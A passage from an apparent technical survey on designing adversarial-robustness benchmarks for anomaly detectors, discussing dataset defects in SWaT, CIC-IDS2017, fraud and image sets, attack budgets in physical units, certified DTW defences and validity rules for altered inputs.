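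All three datasets exist in several versions, so a dataset's name alone doesn't identify the data. iTrust offers SWaT's normal data with and without the first 30 minutes, when the plant was emptying a tank, and in 2019 it removed unstable periods from WADI. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* describes BATADAL as hourly data, whereas Erba and colleagues used 15-minute readings.

iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets*, which covers SWaT and WADI, forbids recipients to share the data with others, "whether in a private or public setting". Anyone building a benchmark on these datasets can publish the code and the row numbers of the split, but each user has to request the data, and publishing altered readings would probably breach the terms.

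HAI is the most promising substitute. It combines physical equipment with a simulation of power generation, and *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest* gives a public GitHub address for it. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* reports that HAI has 86 variables, 50 attack scenarios, four training segments and two test segments, with 4.0% of the test steps anomalous. Fifty attacks is a small sample, but more than SWaT or WADI offers.

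### Network flows: cleaning CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017 records five days of network traffic as flows. A flow summarises one connection by its packet counts, sizes and timings. Researchers found systematic errors in how the original release built and labelled the flows, and have since published corrected versions. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, starts from a corrected version and still finds much to remove. The cleaning runs as follows:

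1. Relabel flows marked "Attempted" as benign, as the dataset's authors recommend.
2. Drop the flow identifier, addresses, ports and timestamp. These could let a detector recognise the attacking machine or the hour of the attack. Dropping constant columns as well leaves 82 numeric features.
3. Remove rows with missing or infinite values. This leaves 2,099,971 flows.
4. Remove exact duplicates, and any set of feature values that occurs under more than one label. This takes out 384,774 flows.
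5. Keep the remaining 1,715,197.

The fourth step removes 18% of the data, consisting of 384,746 copies and 28 flows with conflicting labels. Copies matter because the split can place the same flow both inside and outside the training set. If a flow occurs twice and each copy has a 70% chance of going to the training set, this happens 42% of the time.

Denial-of-service attacks, from one machine or many, make up 94.5% of the 282,293 attack flows in the cleaned data, so a pooled score would mostly reflect them. There are also 7,695 flows from port scans, 6,933 from password guessing, 736 from botnets and 104 from web attacks. Zaro excludes two other families, with 36 and 11 flows, and draws no family-level conclusions from the botnet and web results, which rest on 221 and 32 test flows per run.

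Near-copies remain after exact copies are removed, because flows from one attack session have almost identical statistics. A random split puts them in both the training and test sets. Zaro therefore repeated the experiment with a temporal split, training on the earliest 70% of each family and of the benign traffic, and testing on the rest. For both splits, Zaro set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% on benign traffic from the training period. The last column below gives the lowest detection rate under several attacks, with an L∞ bound of at most 0.2 on standardised, log-scaled features.

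| Detector | Split | Attacks detected, clean | False-positive rate | Attacks detected, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Random | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| | Temporal | 99.5% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
| XGBoost | Random | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| | Temporal | 99.8% | 1.4% | 98.2% |
| Convolutional network | Random | 99.9% | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| | Temporal | 96.2% | 1.6% | 80.3% |

Under the temporal split, the clean detection rates of the two tree models barely change, but their false alarms rise by 40–60% because benign traffic drifts away from the period used to set the threshold. The convolutional network is affected more. The attacks lower its detection rate by 9 points under the random split and by almost 16 under the temporal split, so a benchmark with a random split would have understated the damage.

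Zaro's temporal split still includes every attack family in training, and a single session can fall on both sides of it. Keeping each session on one side would be stricter. This requires the addresses and timestamps that step 2 drops, so the builder should assign sessions to a side before deleting those columns.

### Payment and credit data: counting the frauds

To save computation, Zeng and colleagues draw 10% of each of the four *FraudBench* datasets, then split the sample into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, keeping the share of positive cases constant. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

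| Dataset | Records | Positive | Positives in the test set | Without the 10% sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (CCFD) | 284,807 | 0.17% | about 10 | about 97 |
| Simulated card fraud (Sparkov) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | about 156 | about 1,560 |
| Online fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 590,540 | 3.5% | about 413 | about 4,130 |
| Loan default (LCLD) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | about 5,360 | about 53,600 |

A 10% sample of the card-fraud set's 284,807 records contains 28,481 records, and a fifth of those (5,696) go to the test set. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, the test set would contain about ten frauds (9.7). A detector that catches eight out of ten has a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%.

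Comparing two detectors on the same ten frauds is little better. Only the frauds that one detector catches and the other misses help show which is better. If the detectors were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that caught each of those frauds. The same detector would then catch all of five such frauds with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, and all of six with probability 0.031. The smallest difference that reaches the usual 5% level is therefore six frauds caught by only one detector and none caught by only the other. That is a 60-point difference in recall, and few detectors worth comparing differ by that much.

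Zeng and colleagues test at most about 30 frauds across their three random seeds. Testing on a fifth of the full dataset would include 97. Five-fold testing, in which every record is in the test set exactly once, would include all 480 or so. If computing time is short, the builder can keep every fraud and sample only the legitimate payments, but then has to report the new share of frauds, since PR-AUC depends on it.

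The number of normal records also matters when the threshold allows few false alarms. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on a validation set of about 5,700 payments allows about six false alarms, so the few payments with the highest anomaly scores determine the threshold.

The card-fraud set has a second defect that more data would not fix. To protect cardholders, its publishers transformed 28 of its 30 columns before releasing them, using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original fields with weighted sums of them. They did not release the weights or the field names.

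A small example shows why this rules out any test of validity. Suppose there were only two standardised fields, the payment amount a and the number of earlier payments h, and that PCA turned them into

z₁ = (a + h)/√2 and z₂ = (a − h)/√2.

A thief chooses a but can't change h, which is in the bank's records. An attack that raises z₁ by 0.1 and leaves z₂ alone would have to raise both a and h by about 0.07, so the thief can't carry it out. Raising a alone by 0.1 moves z₁ and z₂ by about 0.07 each. Telling the possible change from the impossible one requires the formulas, which someone who sees only columns called V1 and V2 doesn't have. That person also can't check that an altered record still has a whole number of earlier payments, and can't write a mutability mask because no column corresponds to a field that the thief controls.

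Zeng and colleagues accordingly use the card-fraud set as a negative control, where filtering for validity should change nothing. The loan data are much more informative because some of their fields constrain others. For example, the instalment must follow from the principal, rate and term, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total. Loan default is not fraud, but a borrower who misstates some fields on an application is a believable attacker, and one who can't control the lender's own fields.

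### Bearings and inspection images

The bearing data from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) are a standard test for fault diagnosis in rotating machines. Engineers cut small pits into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball in a motor's bearings and recorded the vibration under four loads. Many papers use ten classes, one for healthy bearings and one for each combination of three fault locations and three pit sizes.

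The data for each class at a given load usually come from one recording of around ten seconds. Researchers cut it into hundreds of short windows, often overlapping, so a random split places parts of the same recording in both the training and test sets. Splitting by load keeps each recording in one set, but the same damaged bearing ran under every load, so a network can still score nearly 100% by recognising the bearing rather than the fault.

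With ten classes, the training and test sets have to share bearings, because each combination of fault location and pit size comes from essentially one bearing. The builder can instead have detectors classify only the fault's location, training on two pit sizes and testing on the third. That split is sound, but it leaves about one unseen bearing per location, which is far too few to rank detectors.

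Image datasets have fewer problems of this kind. MVTec AD contains 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and surface. The training set has 3,629 images without defects, and the test set has 467 without defects and 1,258 with them. VisA has 10,821 photographs of 12 kinds of object, including 1,200 with defects. Pixel brightness is an obvious unit for ε, and almost any small change to a pixel yields a possible image.

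The best detectors exceed 99% AUROC on MVTec AD, so their scores on clean images barely differ, but there is ample room to measure how far those scores fall under attack. The small number of defect-free test images is a bigger problem. There are 467, or about 31 per category, so one false alarm is a false-positive rate of about 3%, and detectors can't be tested at a 1% rate within a category. VisA's usual split has about 80 defect-free test images per object, which is better but still gives coarse rates. Moving some defect-free images from training to testing would help, but it would make results less comparable with published ones.

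VisA's licence allows anyone to publish altered images with attribution, but MVTec AD's allows this only for non-commercial purposes and under the same licence. These terms may exclude companies that want to use the benchmark on their own products.

### The dispute over time-series benchmarks

Many of the defects above have counterparts in the general time-series collections that researchers use to compare detectors. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found four kinds of flaw across four popular collections: those from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, and a set of server data called OMNI.

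The first is that many of the problems are trivial. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic code solves it. Their main example flags any point where the jump from the previous value exceeds a limit based on recent jumps:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u · (moving average of the jumps) + c · (moving standard deviation) + b

With this rule and close variants, they solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1%. For 193 series a constant limit b was enough.

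Anomalies can also be too dense. In some NASA series, a single anomaly covers more than half of the test data. Labels are often doubtful. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh count at least seven more events that equally deserve a label, such as Independence Day. Detecting any of those events counts as a false alarm. Many anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data also come near the end of a series, often because the machine failed and recording stopped, so a detector that always picks the last point scores well.

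Wu and Keogh used the labels to choose the constants for each series by brute-force search. The 86.1% therefore doesn't measure how well a fixed rule would perform in use, and a detector that needs no such tuning solves a harder problem. The search does show that a simple threshold on jumps separates the anomalies from everything else in most of the series.

Trivial anomalies distort a robustness test in a way that Wu and Keogh did not consider. They note that in about half of the NASA series, the anomaly differs from normal values by orders of magnitude. If a reading is 100 standard deviations from normal and the attacker may move it by only 0.1 standard deviations, no attack can hide it. Every detector then gets a high robust score because the anomaly is easy to detect.

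They advised abandoning all four collections and offered a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each test series contains exactly one anomaly. For one series, they confirmed an odd pulse reading against a heart recording made at the same time. For another, they created the anomaly by replacing one step of a person's right foot with a step of the weaker left foot. The detector only has to point to the most likely location, so its answer is either right or wrong. This scoring suits tests of an attacker who wants to divert attention, but it cannot measure false alarms at a threshold.

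Not everyone agreed that the old data were beyond repair. In a discussion of the paper on Numenta's forum, one participant accepted some of the criticism but was unimpressed by the arguments about mislabelling and about anomalies near the end. Liu and Paparrizos gave a more substantial answer in 2024 with their benchmark TSB-AD, which reused many of the old series. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), they removed series with labelling errors, biases or too little context to identify the anomaly. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025) reports that they kept 259 of 367 series from Yahoo, 28 of 58 from Numenta and 228 of 250 from UCR, the archive that Wu and Keogh had built as the remedy. The objection about triviality still applies to the remaining Yahoo series, because removing mislabelled series does not make the others more difficult.

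TSB-AD holds 1,070 series from 40 datasets (*No Scale Left Behind*, 2026). Its test sets contain 350 series with one variable, where 4.5% of time steps are anomalous, and 180 with several variables, where 5.0% are (*PaAno+*, 2026). TSB-AD also excludes point adjustment, a scoring practice that inflates results. Its most useful feature for a benchmark builder is a separate tuning list, which includes 48 single-variable series, so nobody needs to choose settings on the test data. TAB, a newer collection by Jensen, Yang and others (2025), is larger, with 1,635 single-variable series and 29 datasets with several variables.

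Researchers have begun to use TSB-AD to test robustness. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains a detector against a second network that searches for short stretches of normal data whose replacement raises the anomaly score most. It then tests the detector on TSB-AD with increasing noise. This approach tests false alarms and sensor failures more than evasion.

A builder who wants to add evasion attacks needs to change the common way of scaling series. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* rescales each series by the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, which is reasonable when all the data are available in advance. Under attack, however, altering a late reading would change the scaled value of every earlier one, and the detector would use future readings. Zaro avoids both problems by computing the scaling from training data alone.

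### Large collections or a few chosen scenarios

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard collection for tabular data and tests 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than the rest. The code has a permissive licence, and the coverage is far wider than a single team could assemble.

Much of ADBench is unsuitable for attacks. Ten of its datasets come from images and text, which Han and colleagues converted to lists of numbers with a pretrained network. An attacker can change a photograph but can't set those numbers directly, so an altered list may not correspond to any photograph. The anomalies in these datasets are also just examples from another class, downsampled to 5% of the data. The other 47 datasets range from medicine to finance, and each would need its own validity rules and mutability mask.

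*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* questions collections of datasets from several domains even when there is no attacker. It tests a basic method called Quantiles, which scores an input by the fraction of its features that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On *ADBench*, Quantiles came second of five methods by average rank, and its differences from the other four were not statistically significant. Yet it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because no single feature is extreme there. The paper proposes grouping datasets into scenarios defined by the type of anomaly, the type of data, the time available and the objective. According to the paper, a low double-digit number of scenarios should be enough.

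It also presents the opposing case, which is that large collections give researchers a common reference and show whether a method works outside its original setting, and that analysts can look afterwards for the data properties that explain the results. Its reply is that datasets from different fields follow different labelling standards, and that searching many results afterwards will turn up chance patterns.

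Both sides have a point about clean detection, but the case for scenarios is much stronger in an adversarial benchmark, because the threat model, the validity rules and the meaning of ε all depend on the domain. An average over 57 datasets would combine results against 57 different attackers. Collections are still useful as a preliminary check, because a detector's robustness is of little interest if it does poorly on TSB-AD or *ADBench* without any attack.

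### A minimal set

Five datasets cover the main domains with a manageable amount of work, and the benchmark should report a separate result for each. We exclude CWRU because it has too few bearings, and the anonymised card-fraud set because nobody can check its altered records. SWaT and WADI could form an optional track for users who obtain the data from iTrust, so that they can compare their results with earlier attacks on water systems.

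| Dataset | Reason to include it | How to prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tennessee Eastman | Exact labels, named variables and thousands of independent runs | Split by run; add fault-free runs; vary the starting point; report the nearly invisible faults separately |
| HAI, version 21.03 | Physical equipment, 50 attacks and a public download | Count events as well as time steps; check for drift; confirm the licence before releasing altered readings |
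| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | Over 280,000 attack flows after cleaning, with features that have physical meaning | Remove duplicates; split by time, and by session if possible; report each attack family |
| Lending Club loans (LCLD) | Thousands of positive cases, arithmetic rules to check, and a clear division between the borrower's fields and the lender's | Split by application date; state the share of defaults; describe the task as credit risk |
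| VisA | 1,200 defective images, a clear unit for ε and a licence that permits altered copies | Reserve more sound images for testing; publish the file lists |

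## Setting the attack budget in units that mean something

The datasets in a benchmark record brightness levels, pressures, packet counts and dollars, so the same ε permits very different changes in each. Even within one plant, a single limit can be enormous for some readings and negligible for others. Blakely limits how fast each reading in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant may change, in units that include kilopascals per second and mole percent per second, and the highest limit is 5,201 times the lowest.

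Scaling the features to a common range removes this mismatch but hides what the attacker actually does. A builder can recover the meaning in five steps:

1. Choose a distance that grows with the attacker's difficulty or risk.
2. State the space in which the benchmark measures it, and which data supplied the scaling constants.
3. Convert the bound into the physical units of each feature.
4. Compare the result with sensor noise and with what the attacker could plausibly do.
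5. Report the score at several budgets.

### From ε to grey levels, kilopascals and packets

Images are the easiest case because each colour value in an ordinary 8-bit image is a whole number from 0 to 255. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) attacks inspection images with the customary L∞ bound of 8/255, which changes each value by at most eight grey levels.

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack budget of 0.5/255, or half a grey level, for surveillance video. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so rounding removes any smaller change and turns a change of exactly half a level into either nothing or a full level, depending on the software. This budget therefore describes an attacker who can feed unrounded pixel values straight into the network. If the attacker has to supply a file, the benchmark should save and reload each attacked image before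 scoring it.

The number of values in the input also matters. If an L∞ bound lets each of n values change by ε, the largest possible L2 change is ε√n. A bound of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a 32×32 colour image (3,072 values) and up to 12.2 on a 224×224 one (150,528 values). An L2 bound copied from small images to large ones becomes much stricter. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 0.5 moves each value by 2.3 grey levels on the small image and by a third of a level on the large one.

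For standardised sensor readings, ε is measured in standard deviations. Pozdnyakov and colleagues use windows of 32 time steps and 52 sensors, or 1,664 values, so an L∞ bound of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to about 2.04. Each reading can change by a twentieth of its sensor's standard deviation, which depends on the data used to compute it. Suppose a pressure ranges over 60 kPa in total, with a standard deviation of 2 kPa in normal operation and 10 kPa when the data include faults. An ε of 0.1 then means 0.2 kPa if the builder standardises using normal data, 1 kPa if the data include faults, and 6 kPa if the builder instead scales each sensor's full range to run from 0 to 1. Three papers could therefore all report ε = 0.1 while allowing pressure changes that differ by up to a factor of 30.

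Network flows often need a logarithmic scale, because packet counts and durations vary over several orders of magnitude. Zaro takes the logarithm of 1 + |x|, restores the sign of x, and then standardises the result. If σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale, adding ε to the standardised value adds εσ to the logarithm. In the original units, this gives

1 + |x′| = (1 + |x|) · exp(εσ)

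so the attacker multiplies the feature rather than adding to it. Across the 42 features that the attacker may change, the median factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. A typical feature with a value of 1,000 bytes could rise to about 1,180, 1,900 or 5,000 bytes. The factor varies a lot between features, however. At ε = 0.5, the middle half of them have factors from 2.4 to 13.

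Zaro keeps 0.5 as a stress test but treats budgets up to 0.2 as plausible, because someone who controls the sending rate and packet sizes can roughly double a typical feature. This judgement depends on the conversion, since 0.2 alone doesn't show whether a budget is realistic.

### Noise at one end, alarms at the other

Sensor noise gives a natural lower reference point. If the pressure sensor in the example has a random error of 0.3 kPa, an operator won't notice a change of 0.1 kPa. If the plant logs whole kilopascals, rounding removes most changes of that size, as it does a change of half a grey level in an image.

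A change smaller than the noise can still do a lot of damage. In Pozdnyakov and colleagues' tests at ε = 0.03, random changes lowered a simple neural network's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.88, while FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, lowered it to 0.54. Random changes largely cancel out over 1,664 readings, whereas FGSM's add up. Comparing a change with the noise therefore shows how hard it is to notice, but not how much damage it does.

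At the other end, a plant's ordinary limit alarms catch readings that leave their permitted range. Blakely uses both reference points to define four severity tiers. The range of each channel comes from engineering limits where the plant declares them, and otherwise from recorded data. The tiers then differ in where the altered values fall:

- Tier 1 copies the channel's own mean and variance. For one simulator channel, this gives a standard deviation of about 5% of the permitted range.
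- Tier 2 widens the standard deviation to about a sixth of the range.
- Tier 3 concentrates values near the two limits.
- Tier 4 widens the range itself, by ten of the channel's standard deviations on each side.

Blakely bases the main results on tier 2, where the plant most needs a detector. Tier 1 disturbances are hard to tell from normal variation by construction, and a limit alarm can handle the disturbances in tiers 3 and 4 that leave the range.

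These tiers limit the values a reading may take, while ε limits how far it may move from its true value. The permitted range is often the more realistic limit for an attacker who forges sensor readings, because the operator never sees the true reading and can only judge whether the forged one looks normal. But an attacker who controls every sensor could stay within the range by replaying old readings, so the budget also has to limit how many sensors the attacker controls.

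### Counting sensors, devices and dollars

Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) combine the two kinds of limit in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*. Their attacker may alter at most five sensors, each by up to a tenth of its range, but not the sensor whose alarm the attack is meant to change. They justify the limit by arguing that breaking into a sensor and keeping access to it takes resources, and that operators usually protect the critical sensors.

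The attack was tested on two detectors that learn which sensors depend on one another. On SWaT, it cut one detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.38 and the other's from 0.88 to 0.44. The choice of sensors mattered a great deal. When the five were picked with a simpler rule, the second detector's F1 score fell only to 0.68. A benchmark that limits the number of sensors should therefore either let the attack search for the best set or fix the set and publish it.

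The L0 norm is a poor measure of this effort because it counts altered values. Altering five sensors over a window of 100 time steps changes up to 500 values, but controlling a sensor for 100 steps may take little more effort than controlling it for one. The number of sensors can also be a poor measure, since one programmable logic controller may report readings from many of them. A better measure is the number of devices the attacker has to break into.

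For fraud, money is a more natural unit. The builder can give each change a price and require the total to stay below a limit C:

cost(δ) = c₁(δ₁) + c₂(δ₂) + … ≤ C

A hypothetical thief wants to take $1,000 from a stolen card. The thief can avoid an alarm by lowering the amount to $600, or by lowering it to $950 and paying $10 to make the connection appear to come from the victim's city. The first option costs $400 and the second $60, so a budget of $100 allows only the second. If the standard deviation of payments is $250, an L∞ bound of 0.1 standard deviations allows the thief to change the amount by only $25, which rules out both options even though a real thief would gladly accept either.

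This suggests scoring detectors in the same units, by how much the thief keeps after paying for the evasion. The weakness is that somebody has to guess the prices, and they change over time. A benchmark should publish its price list and repeat the test with prices halved and doubled. If the ranking of detectors changes, it depends too much on the guessed prices.

### Dynamic time warping and its certificate

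The usual norms treat a short delay as a large change. Compare the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), where the same pulse comes one step later. The L∞ distance is 1, as large as if the pulse had vanished. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead matches the two series in order, and lets one reading match several neighbouring readings in the other series. The distance is the smallest total difference over all such matchings π:

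DTW(x, x′) = min over π of √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² ), summed over the matched pairs (i, j)

The two pulses match perfectly, so their DTW distance is 0.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) distance suits an attacker who can delay reports or stretch a signal, but it doesn't suit every time series. If the fault is a valve opening late, DTW may put the fault at distance 0 from normal operation. Limiting how many time steps apart matched readings can be reduces this problem, but the limit also needs to be converted into real time. Four steps are four seconds on SWaT but 12 minutes on the Tennessee Eastman data.

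*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector with a certified radius e. With at least 99.9% confidence, no change to a window within DTW distance e can alter the detector's decision, whether by hiding an anomaly or by causing a false alarm.

The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the window 1,000 times, scores each copy, and uses the median as the anomaly score. A change of L2 size r can lower this median no further than the percentile Φ(−r/σ) of the unaltered window's noisy scores, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With r = σ = 0.5, this is the 16th percentile. If that percentile is above the threshold, no change of L2 size 0.5 can prevent the alarm. A second step converts the L2 radius to a DTW radius, which is smaller because warping lets the attacker make some changes without increasing the DTW distance.

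Liu and colleagues applied the method to three detectors on eight datasets. With σ = 0.5, the mean certified radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and between 11% and 99.9% of windows had a radius above zero. For one detector on NASA's SMAP data, the mean was 0.037. A SMAP window has 50 time steps and 25 channels, so an L2 change of 0.037 spread evenly would move each of its 1,250 values by about 0.001.

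A certified decision can also be wrong. The 99.9% figure comes from a detector run on card-fraud data. When Liu and colleagues added the defence, its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003, which made it useless even though almost all its decisions were stable. They also report a certified F1 score, which counts only correct alarms that no permitted attack can suppress. On SMAP, with σ raised to 1.0, this score was about 0.5 at a DTW distance of 0.2.

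The radii may be too large. The formula for the second step assumes that the attacker does best by putting all of the change that adds to the DTW distance into one time step, but spreading it out can give the same L2 change with a smaller DTW distance. Take a window of 16 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.2, and suppose the L2 radius is 1. The formula gives a DTW radius of 0.43. Now replace each 0 with 0.25 and each 0.2 with −0.05. The L2 change is exactly 1, but the DTW distance is only about 0.40. A slightly larger change would exceed the L2 radius, where the guarantee ends, while staying within the supposed DTW radius.

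The largest reported radii, between 2.2 and 2.3, also don't fit the stated settings. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even the lowest score can't bound a percentile below about the 0.7th. This limits the L2 radius to about 1.23 when σ = 0.5, and the DTW radius can't be larger.

An attack with a DTW budget of 1.0 cut the undefended detector's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.08 on one series from the UCR archive. Under attack, a defence with an L2 certificate scored 0.76 and the DTW defence scored 0.95. Point adjustment inflates all of these scores. The budget is also far above most of the certified radii, so the result shows resistance to one attack rather than a guarantee.

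Until the radii are corrected, it seems safer to set two separate limits for time series, a maximum delay in seconds and a maximum change in physical units. An engineer can check both against the plant, which is hard to do with a DTW distance of 0.2.

### Steps, restarts and queries

Two tests with the same ε can use very different amounts of computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal computing budgets among the reasons published attack results are hard to compare, along with incompatible metrics and inconsistent implementations.

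*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) shows that a high score against an attack with a small computing budget does not mean a longer attack would do little further damage. It tested 42 image encoders with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200, using five restarts each time. The score after 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with how much further an encoder's score fell, with a rank correlation of −0.006. A measure based on how far the attack had already reduced each encoder's margin predicted the fall much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

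The longer test needs 1,000 gradient computations for each input instead of 50. For an attacker with a private copy of the model, the extra computations only take more computer time, so a low step limit doesn't reflect a real constraint. The evaluator should increase the steps and restarts until the score stops falling, and report how many of each that took.

An attack that starts from a random point can cross the whole allowed region only if the number of steps times the step size is at least 2ε. Xaviar and Ardakanian's attack takes ten steps of 0.01 within a bound of ε = 0.1, so a value that starts at −0.1 can get no further than 0. Their five random starts help, but 20 steps would have removed the problem.

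Counting model evaluations is also better than counting steps. Each anomaly score from Liu and colleagues' detector requires 1,000 evaluations, so an evaluation limit that is generous for an ordinary detector might not cover a single attack step against this one. Equal step counts would be fairer to the attacker but would require 1,000 times as much computation from the evaluator. The benchmark should include both the evaluation count and the step count.

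Queries to a live detector are different because they expose the attacker. Zaro's black-box attack goes through the 42 modifiable features twice and tries an increase and a decrease for each, which takes up to 168 queries per flow. Five passes would take up to 420, but on the two tree models at ε = 0.5 they lowered detection by only about 0.1 percentage points more than two passes did. Against a live system, each query is a real flow, and most would raise an alarm until the attack succeeded. A realistic limit is the number of alarms an attacker can set off before someone responds.

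### Reporting a curve over ε

Even a well-chosen ε gives only one point. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should instead use the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs that a model still gets right as the permitted change grows. For a detector at a fixed threshold, let rᵢ be the size of the smallest change that hides anomaly i, with rᵢ = 0 if the detector misses it anyway. The share of the N anomalies it still detects is

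D(ε) = (number of anomalies with rᵢ > ε) / N

If the smallest changes that hide five faults from a detector are 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.3 and 1.5, the detector finds 80% of the faults without an attack, 60% at ε = 0.05 and 40% at ε = 0.1. Minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change, can estimate the whole curve of detection rate against ε with one run per anomaly. They may miss a smaller change that works, so the true curve can lie below the estimate.

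Zaro's results show how much an evaluation can miss by using a single attack budget. The table gives the share of attack flows that four detectors still caught under the black-box attack, at a 1% false-positive rate. The factor for ε = 0.1 is calculated from the others.

| ε | Typical factor | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
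| 0.1 | about 1.4 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

At ε = 0.1 all four detectors look equally robust. At 0.5, the best and worst are 81 percentage points apart.

Curves can also cross. Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured accuracy at 20 values of ε, in steps of 0.015 up to 0.3. The table shows one neural network under FGSM, with and without two defences: rounding the inputs to a coarse grid and training the network on attacked examples.

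| Network | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Rounded inputs | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Training on attacked examples | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Rounding is the best of the three at ε = 0.03 and the worst at 0.12. Someone who tested only one budget could honestly report either result. Averaging over the curve would give a single ranking, but that ranking would depend on the largest budget tested.

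A curve can also reveal a faulty test. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained another network on FGSM examples with ε fixed at 0.1. Its clean accuracy stayed at 0.90, and it resisted FGSM at 0.1 but not at 0.05 or 0.2. The network isn't truly robust at 0.1, because an attacker with that budget can also use the smaller changes that succeeded at 0.05. Testing at 0.1 alone would have made the defence look excellent, with no loss of clean accuracy. True accuracy under attack never rises as ε grows, so for each input the benchmark should count an evasion at any ε as an evasion at every larger ε.

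### Whether to keep standard bounds

Published tests of detectors already use several bounds, and only the one for images is close to a standard.

| Domain | Bound | What it permits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection images | L∞, 8/255 | Eight grey levels per colour value | Nafez and colleagues, *PatchGuard* |
| Surveillance video | L∞, 0.5/255 | Half a grey level | Nafez and colleagues, *FrameShield* |
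| Chemical plant | L∞, up to 0.3 | 30% of a sensor's standard deviation | Pozdnyakov and colleagues |
| Water and air-quality sensors | L∞, 0.1, on at most five sensors | A tenth of each sensor's range | Xaviar and Ardakanian |
| Network flows | L∞, up to 0.2 on a log scale | Roughly doubling a typical feature | Zaro |
| Payments and loans | L∞, 0.1 | A tenth of a standard deviation for numerical fields | Zeng and colleagues |

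The case for a fixed bound is that it stops researchers from picking the ε at which their own method looks best. *FrameShield* shows the risk. It uses an ε of 0.5/255 because training with 1/255 or 2/255 left the detector close to random guessing even without an attack. Choosing a training setting this way is sensible, but the result is unrelated to what an attacker can do. The smallest change that an 8-bit file can reliably store is one full grey level, which is twice the tested bound.

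One argument against a standard budget is that researchers easily come to use it out of habit. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran four attacks on image models at an ε of 8/255 because that was the default in its attack software. It lists this as a limitation, since nothing shows that the findings hold at another ε, and calls testing several values the most informative check it left out. A poorly chosen standard can also make a benchmark uninformative, as an ε of 0.1 would have done for Zaro's four detectors.

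Fixed bounds are worth keeping within a domain if the benchmark states them in physical units and sets them before anyone sees the results. A bound such as "at most double the packet count" or "at most 0.5 kPa" keeps its meaning when someone retrains the detector with different scaling, but ε = 0.1 does not. The benchmark can then report the score at the fixed bound as its main result, along with the full curve to show whether the ranking depends on the chosen bound. A benchmark that covers both photographs and pressures is better off without a shared ε, because it makes scores look comparable across domains when they are not.

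## Keeping attacked inputs valid

A budget limits how far an attack may move each value, but a record can stay within the budget and still be impossible. If someone raises a loan by $800 and cuts its monthly instalment by $25, both changes are small, yet no lender would issue that loan at the same rate and term. A benchmark should count an altered input as an evasion only if it meets three requirements:

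- The altered input could exist. A network flow, for example, must have a whole number of packets.
- The attacker could make the change. A borrower can misstate an income but can't edit a credit bureau's records.
- The anomaly is still an anomaly. A saboteur who reopens a valve to avoid the alarm has given up the sabotage.

Most research covers only part of this list. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers that propose attacks on models of tabular data. Of these, 44 consider the first two requirements in some form. Only 13 cover permitted values, relations between features and fields the attacker can't change, and only six deal with the third requirement.

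### Four protocols for the same attack

Zeng and colleagues designed *FraudBench* to measure how much the treatment of these rules affects a result. They keep the data, model, ε and random seed the same and vary only the protocol:

- Protocol A ignores the rules.
- Protocol B runs the same attack as A, then discards every altered record that breaks a rule.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack.
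- Protocol C2 does the same, but also uses a mutability mask to stop the attack from changing fields outside the attacker's control.

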